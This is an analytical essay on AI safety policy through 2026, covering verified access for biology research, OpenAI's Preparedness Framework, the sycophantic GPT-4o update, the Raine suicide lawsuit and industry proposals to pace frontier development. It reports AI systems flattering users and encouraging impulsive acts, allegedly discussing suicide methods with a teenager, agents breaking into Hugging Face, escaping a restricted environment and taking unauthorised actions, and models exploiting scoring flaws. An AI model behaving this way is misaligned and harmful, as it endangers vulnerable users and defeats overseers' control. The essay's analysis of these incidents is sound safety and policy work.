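Verified access lets a developer rely partly on who is making a request instead of judging the request alone. In 2025 Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept information secure. Its newer Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives approved researchers a version of Claude with looser biology safeguards.

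OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its ordinary models for biological work. The company also built GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for biology and drug discovery, which it first offered only to selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that these customers had to be working to improve human health, doing legitimate research and maintaining strong security.

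In the invented example of a million requests, suppose that 40,000 of the 50,000 false positives come from scientists whose employers a company can check, and that one of the ten malicious requests also comes from such a scientist. Exempting all these scientists would remove 40,000 false positives, and the company would catch about one fewer malicious request. Improving the filter alone is unlikely to remove so many false positives while missing so few additional malicious requests.

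But the verified attacker could be the most dangerous of the ten, because they already have a laboratory, training and access to pathogens. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context. Checking where someone works can confirm that they are a scientist, but not what the results are for. This is a reason to loosen the filter for verified users without removing it. OpenAI still monitors institutions in its special access programme for abuse and blocks answers about weapons. Marshall and colleagues would keep their most dangerous category of topics closed even to ordinary verified researchers.

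Setting up verification also takes time. On 27 August, 11 weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the first participants had enrolled. Other biologists and chemists were still limited to the Opus models. When Anthropic released *Claude Mythos 5.2* in November, life scientists could apply to use the strongest model's biological abilities.

Protein design gives an idea of what they were waiting for. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and asked it for proteins that bind to 12 targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organisations tested the results, and nearly half of the designs worked, against the usual 10 to 15 per cent. At that rate, a laboratory would have to test about 100 designs to get 50 working proteins, instead of 330 to 500. But better binders do not guarantee better medicines. Axios reported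 that when OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April, no drug fully discovered or designed by AI had completed the last stage of clinical trials. A delay of a few months at the design stage may therefore make patients wait a few months longer for a drug, or make no difference to them if the drug would have failed anyway.

Some scientists have to wait longer for access. OpenAI's special access programme is only for institutions with a service agreement with the company, which favours large customers over small laboratories and independent researchers. Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

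Researchers also give up some privacy. Anthropic argues that safe access requires information about accounts and institutions, and enough stored data to detect misuse. It says scientists have inadvertently revealed secrets to Claude, which it considers useful for defence. The same monitoring might deter a drug company with an unpatented molecule.

Verification does not help scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Chikungunya, the virus in one of the September cases, has no licensed treatment. A researcher looking for one in an unsupported country cannot apply for verification, however strong the evidence of good intentions.

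## Chatbot harms and what OpenAI's safety framework tracked

OpenAI restricted biology questions under its Preparedness Framework, a safety framework that deals with catastrophes. It revised the framework in April 2025. That month, it also released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. A teenager died by suicide the same month after long conversations with ChatGPT.

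OpenAI may have put product goals ahead of both protecting users and long-term safety research, rather than neglecting users because it was preoccupied with far risks. It later lost or broke up much of its long-term safety effort, and former staff say it had given that work too little computing power.

### What the framework tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of rules the company first published in December 2023. It tracks three kinds of capability, each with two thresholds.

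| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training real help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Breaks into many hardened real-world systems without human help |
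| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical, so it promised to halt development of any model that reached that level until it had done so. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, it must announce the change, stay stricter than the competitor and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

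OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk from it passes five tests:

- there is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm;
- the company can measure the capability;
- the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars;
- nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021;
- the harm would be immediate, or nobody could remedy it.

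OpenAI chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It wrote that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

Persuasion was a tracked category until the April revision. OpenAI (2025) still listed it in a February update for the Paris summit. The old Critical threshold for persuasion, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

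OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead rely on its Model Spec (the public description of how it wants its models to behave), limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. It also said it would keep studying how its models affect users' emotional well-being.

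OpenAI's reasoning is incomplete because the company did not say which of the five tests persuasion failed. The revision also created a second tier, the research categories, for dangers that do not yet qualify for tracking, and OpenAI left persuasion out of that tier too. As thezvi argues, OpenAI is still responsible for its own part even though a wider response is needed.

The revision also loosened some rules on far risks. It moved nuclear and radiological dangers down to the research tier, along with a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall that the company had updated the framework but complained that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

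Keeping persuasion on the list would probably not have protected distressed users. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had rated its persuasion risk as borderline medium in 2024, and the old framework allowed the release of any model rated medium or lower. The persuasion tests measured changes in political opinion, not whether the chatbot would agree with a lonely person for hours.

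### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025, nine days after the date on the new framework, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

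OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of what went wrong. A model is trained to give answers that score well on several reward signals. OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new signal weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

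Standard tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was "slightly off". The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the problem for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots. Managers had to decide whether to launch the update despite the testers' unease, and they launched it because the users liked it.

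The Preparedness Framework did not block the launch, because it covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and greater flattery is not a gain in capability. Most of the other tests that could block a launch were designed to find harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. The company admitted that its reviews of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than those for tracked risks.

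Delaying the update would have done little harm. Users would have waited perhaps two weeks for a slightly improved chatbot, and no far risk would have increased in the meantime. By comparison, if the update seriously harmed one in 100,000 of those 500 million people, it harmed 5,000 people.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died on 11 April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and later confided in it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* gives the family's account, which no court has yet tested.

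The Raines allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son Adam, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a farewell note. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but the company's systems never ended a conversation. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

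Much of the complaint concerns the chatbot's rules. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told the chatbot to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, the company replaced them with the Model Spec, in which it told the chatbot to let distressed users feel heard, point them to crisis services and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on situations that require extra care.

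The Raines believe OpenAI made these changes to keep people engaged. The quoted rules support this only in part. The 2022 guidelines covered material that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, not every conversation about suicide, and the 2025 version still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm. Safety could also be a reason to stay in the conversation, since an abrupt refusal could leave a desperate person more alone, but that reason does not justify answering questions about methods.

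The family's point about testing is stronger. GPT-4o had scored 100 per cent on a test of single-question requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5 per cent when OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several turns. The later test may have been harder in other ways, but OpenAI acknowledged on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards could weaken over long exchanges. According to the complaint, Adam averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March.

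### From percentages to people

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated the share of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The shares in the table come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The Australian Psychological Society put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, so the 0.15% who show signs of suicidal planning would be about 1.2 million people (0.0015 × 800 million).

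| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the rows cannot be added to give a total. Because these conversations are so rare, even a small error rate would change the estimates a lot. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of all users as suicidal, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The method will also have missed people who hid their intentions.

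Above all, the figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, because any product with 800 million users will have many who are in crisis. Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide and still die by suicide. He based this on the worldwide suicide rate and the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT, so his estimate also measures reach. If the chatbot contributed to 3 per cent of those deaths, it would be a factor in about 2,300 a year, enough to meet the framework's standard of thousands of deaths, but the net effect would be zero if it also prevented as many. No published evidence shows which case is closer to the truth.

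Even a harm of that size might not qualify for tracking, because suicide is not a new outcome and a company can correct a chatbot while the deaths are still accumulating. Like California's SB 53, which counts only single incidents, OpenAI's framework is poorly suited to harm that builds up one person at a time.

OpenAI's improvements in the autumn suggest that much of the bad behaviour was avoidable, since they took about ten weeks and required no scientific breakthrough. The company estimated that unsatisfactory answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65 per cent since the mid-August version of its GPT-5 model. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77 to 91 per cent. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of answers.

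### The promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. The company promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the four years.

The Raines' lawyers overstate OpenAI's promise when they describe it as 20 per cent of the company's computing resources for safety research. OpenAI promised a fixed amount, which would fall to 2 per cent of the total if its computing power grew tenfold.

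Even so, the team does not seem to have received its share. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for compute and that the team never got close to 20 per cent. Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

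OpenAI has published no accounts that would confirm or refute this. It could have planned to deliver most of the computing power later, but the team meant to use it lasted only ten months. The episode is a reason to ask for outside checks on any similar commitment, including the limits on AI capability that Altman proposed in November 2026.

GPT-4o launched the same week as the resignations. The Raines allege that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May, a day before a Google event, overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, and compressed months of planned safety tests into one week. According to their complaint, the team that tests for catastrophic risks later admitted that the process had been "squeezed". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet release dates. OpenAI told The Washington Post in 2024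 that it had not cut corners.

Later plaintiffs have added statements by former executives. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes Sutskever accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, accusing him of "creating chaos". Plaintiffs' lawyers chose these quotations, which concern Altman's management more than any particular test. The account of the shortened schedule matters more here because it means the same deadline reduced the checks for both weapons and self-harm.

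### Teenagers, lawsuits and new rules by late 2026

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI said that over the next 120 days it would strengthen protections for teenagers and send conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which apply safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The Raines objected that the new parental controls were optional and that a teenager could still open an account without a parent's consent. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to estimate users' ages and apply stricter settings to likely minors, and in February it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. California's SB 243 now requires a suicide-prevention protocol for companion chatbots.

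Commercial pressure continued alongside these measures. On 14 October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax most restrictions. He promised a chatbot with more of what people had liked about GPT-4o. The estimate implying that 1.2 million users showed signs of suicidal planning appeared 13 days later.

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version has five values, including harm minimisation and care, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It drops much of the detailed guidance on style and leaves more to the model's judgement. That could help in a crisis, where what a user asks for may be the opposite of what would help them. A fixed rule, such as never quitting the conversation, cannot adapt to that. But outsiders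 can check a model against a fixed rule more easily than against a value like care.

The lawsuits have multiplied without reaching a verdict on the main questions. In February 2026 a judge grouped 12 cases to be handled together and paused them until a trial judge was appointed, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. In April a federal judge allowed a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself to proceed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A judge did not approve a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in the grouped cases until August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

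In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's death, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two over psychosis. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that another family sued, alleging that the chatbot drew up a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive.

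### Did planning for catastrophe cause the neglect?

OpenAI formalised its checks for dangerous capabilities first, which made it easier for managers to overrule staff who worried about how a model behaved. The best evidence for this is the company's admission about its reviews. Staff who found a dangerous biological capability had a threshold, a report and an advisory group that could recommend against release, while those who found the new GPT-4o a little odd had only their impression.

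But that only explains why the warning was weak. It doesn't explain why managers preferred user ratings to it. The researchers who studied emotional reliance already worked at OpenAI, but their work had not become part of the launch process because the teams were separate. The decision to drop persuasion can't explain Adam Raine's death either, since he died four days before the date on the revised framework.

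Commercial pressure explains both failures better than a diversion of resources from users to far risks. OpenAI fitted its testing of GPT-4o in 2024 to a launch date, and it released the flattering update in 2025 because users approved of it. The people working on far risks said they were short of computing power and time, but they should have been well supplied if resources had been diverted to them.

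Altman has offered a different justification for releasing models early. On the day Adam died, he told a TED audience that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". This is a legitimate argument for accepting some near harm to reduce a far risk, but it depends on the company acting on the feedback. OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages but never stopped a conversation. The company did train the model on the thumbs-up ratings, which made it worse.

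Character.AI, a companion chatbot service once valued at over $1 billion, is a useful comparison because it was not a frontier developer with a large programme on catastrophic risk. Families sued it too, beginning in October 2024 with what their lawyers call the first wrongful-death case against an AI company. It barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025, and Futurism reported that it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, according to the company, which said the sale would not include minors' accounts and data. This is only one company, with a different product, but it shows that a chatbot business can face the same accusations without being distracted by far risks. The bankruptcy also weakens the case for relying on the courts to protect users, because later victims may find little money left to claim.

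To address chatbot harms, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models in October 2025. It did not have to stop tracking biological weapons, cyberattacks or self-improving AI to do so.

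## Slowing the development of frontier models

In March 2023 campaigners asked AI companies to pause training stronger models, but none of the leading developers did. On 30 November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals for slowing down, and Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next large training run. Both companies now advocate pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. If stronger models would have cured diseases, some people who might have lived will die during the delay.

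### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

The petition's signatories had worries ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to the loss of control of civilisation. They wrote that society must not leave decisions about such risks to "unelected tech leaders", in a text reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). They also quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and said that this point had come.

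The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Four of its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected within days. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* describes the harms of AI as "real and present" and attributes them to the people and companies that deploy it. The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour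 practices.

Critics of the open letter calling for a pause were right that it would have done little for existing victims. GPT-4 and every weaker system, including biased hiring programs, would have stayed in use. This made the pause incomplete but not harmful, and a government could have combined it with the rules these critics wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected instead that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

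### How Amodei changed his mind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began 2026 opposed to any substantial slowdown. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called the idea untenable, because other companies would build the same systems almost as quickly and authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. He wanted limited rules, warning that government intervention could destroy economic value and coerce people who might turn out to be right about the risks. He thought much stronger action might become necessary, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

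In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies then signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Anthropic soon disclosed that it had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

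By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. This progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. Second, although the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, he argued that more capable agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

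These reasons fit the condition he had set in January, since both concern new evidence of danger. They do less to answer his January objection that rivals would carry on. He therefore proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
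3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

### What the extra time is for

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models in 2026 do show such behaviour, so researchers can find out what causes it and test remedies. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

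His argument about 2023 is persuasive for alignment research but not for everything else. Legislators could have used the time, since it took California until 2025 to pass a bill on catastrophic AI risk that its governor would sign. Companies could have improved their security against theft. The argument also provides a useful test for anyone who proposes a delay now, which is whether they can say what work will be done in that time and how outsiders will know it was done.

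### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
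- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

None of the four limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord is voluntary, although it mentions that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories gave up little at the time, and how much the accord reduces risk depends on whether they do more than they would have anyway.

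### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a risk that was foreseeable, imminent and above the threshold in California's SB 53 (50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

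Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July. Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft could make stopping a dangerous model even harder. The draft set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

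The word "imminent" is a particular problem for far risks, because a government that expected a loss of control in two years could not have used the power to slow development now. The draft would also have protected Anthropic's business. In June the Commerce Department's order led the company to switch off Fable 5 the same evening. Under the draft, officials would first have had to persuade a judge. A court hearing might have prevented that poorly targeted order, but it could also delay a justified one.

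Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft left out pacing partly because the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic had started with such a weak one.

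### A training run postponed by six weeks

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was more specific. It still rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also pace the frontier and set speed limits so that AI could not take over its own development entirely.

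He also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months.

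Anthropic kept selling every current model, but customers will probably get the next one later. The company did not pause its smaller experiments and expects these to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all". It may extend the delay if it judges its own progress on safety and security unsatisfactory in January.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on improving AI. Amodei recommends that the law require at least 60 days. A company that goes first may reasonably accept a shorter wait than it wants for everyone, because its rivals do not have to wait at all. But 14 days may be too short if finding dangerous behaviour takes 60.

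### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted environment, and said the pause had "a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two executives did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

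A limit also needs a unit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining (lower is better). If a model always gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which would be about 2.1 in this example.

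Better algorithms can let a developer train an equally good model with less computing power, and so stay under California's compute threshold. A limit based on perplexity would still apply, because the model's perplexity would be the same. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, preferred perplexity to compute for this reason. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity scores, even though this showed competitors how far the company had got.

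Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Models learn to solve science problems and write code in this later stage of training, and pretraining loss does not reflect those gains. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning. This might also make them less safe, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit flaws in how its work is scored.

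Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of this gap for open models. It found that models with the same perplexity still improved over time about half as fast as the best open models did, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same is true of closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into the later stages. Perplexity could be one of several measures in an agreement, but it would be a weak limit on its own.

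### What a year's delay costs in lives

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a slowdown would harm people whom earlier cures would have helped, even if nobody can identify them in advance.

Suppose that only people now alive count and that each life counts equally. A one-year delay breaks even when the lives it costs equal the lives it saves on average:

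Δp × N = f × D, so Δp = f × D / N

Here Δp is the fall in the probability that AI kills everyone, N is the world's population of about 8.2 billion, D is the number of deaths in a year, about 60 million, and f is the share of those deaths that AI would have prevented. If f is 0.3, the delay costs 18 million lives, and

Δp = 0.3 × 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0022

The delay would therefore have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to about 4.8 per cent. AI would not start preventing 30 per cent of deaths overnight, but if its benefits grow gradually and every step comes a year late, the shortfalls over all the later years still add up to one year's worth of the final benefit.

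| Assumptions | Fall in probability needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI would have prevented 30% of deaths | 0.22 |
| AI would have prevented 1% of deaths | 0.007 |
| AI would have prevented every death | 0.73 |
| 30% of deaths, counting years of life | 0.055 |
| 30% of deaths, counting future generations | 0.00022 |

The row on years of life is based on the assumptions that each prevented death gives someone 10 more years and that extinction would take 40 years from the average person. Many people who die in a given year are old, so counting years makes waiting look less harmful. That would change if AI could also stop ageing, because an 80-year-old would then lose as many future years by dying as a child would. The last row is based on the assumption that 8.2 trillion people will live if humanity survives, a thousand times the present population, and it gives them all equal weight.

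The case for a delay depends on whether it improves safety. If companies spend the year waiting and then do what they would have done anyway, Δp is zero and 18 million people die with no benefit. If there is only a one in ten chance that companies use the year well, doing so must lower the risk by about 2.2 percentage points to justify the delay.

For Anthropic's six-week delay, the same method gives about two million lives lost and a break-even point of 0.025 percentage points. The true loss is probably much smaller, because the company expects to make up some of the time, other developers are still training models, and new treatments must pass clinical trials that a better model cannot shorten much. But the delay would also do little to protect patients if another company built an equally dangerous model on the original schedule.

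### Future generations and Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of the table's last row in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He imagined that humanity could eventually settle the surrounding galaxies and support enormous numbers of people. Every second of delay wastes some of the stars' energy, which could have sustained lives, and this seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible.

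Bostrom concluded that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should care about safety far more than speed. A delay loses a tiny fraction of a future that might last billions of years, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts one billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to ten million years. A one-year delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by more than one in a billion.

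Bostrom's argument for accepting delay to reduce risk assumes that possible people count as much as actual ones, that their lives would be good, and that well-being counts equally whenever it occurs. Someone who rejects any of these can reject the conclusion. Bostrom recognised in the same paper that speed matters more to people who care only about those already alive, because they may not survive a long wait. Even someone who accepts all three assumptions still has to show that a particular delay lowers the risk.

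### Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing

Bostrom took up the interests of people now alive 23 years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately gives longer lives on average than never launching if

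(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people could otherwise expect, the limit would be one in three.

Development can be delayed without being abandoned, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety work lowers the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short when safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon falls, and also when safety hardly improves, because waiting achieves little. Moderately slow progress justifies the longest waits. Discounting later years by 3 per cent a year lengthens the delay in the basic model, and so does assuming that people value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth.

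His assumptions imply that waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of the launch by more than the share of people who would die that year, multiplied by the chance that a launch would succeed. If people have an average of 40 years left to live and the same chance of dying every year, 2.5 per cent die annually. If the risk of the launch is 20 per cent, another year of waiting must lower it by more than about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

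Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 per cent would mean 205 million deaths a year worldwide, more than three times the actual number, so it overstates the harm of short delays. Suppose that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls at a rate of 10 per cent a year. The best wait is about 9 years with Bostrom's death rate and about 21 with the actual rate of about 0.73 per cent. But the death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged, so the best wait on his other assumptions lies somewhere between the two.

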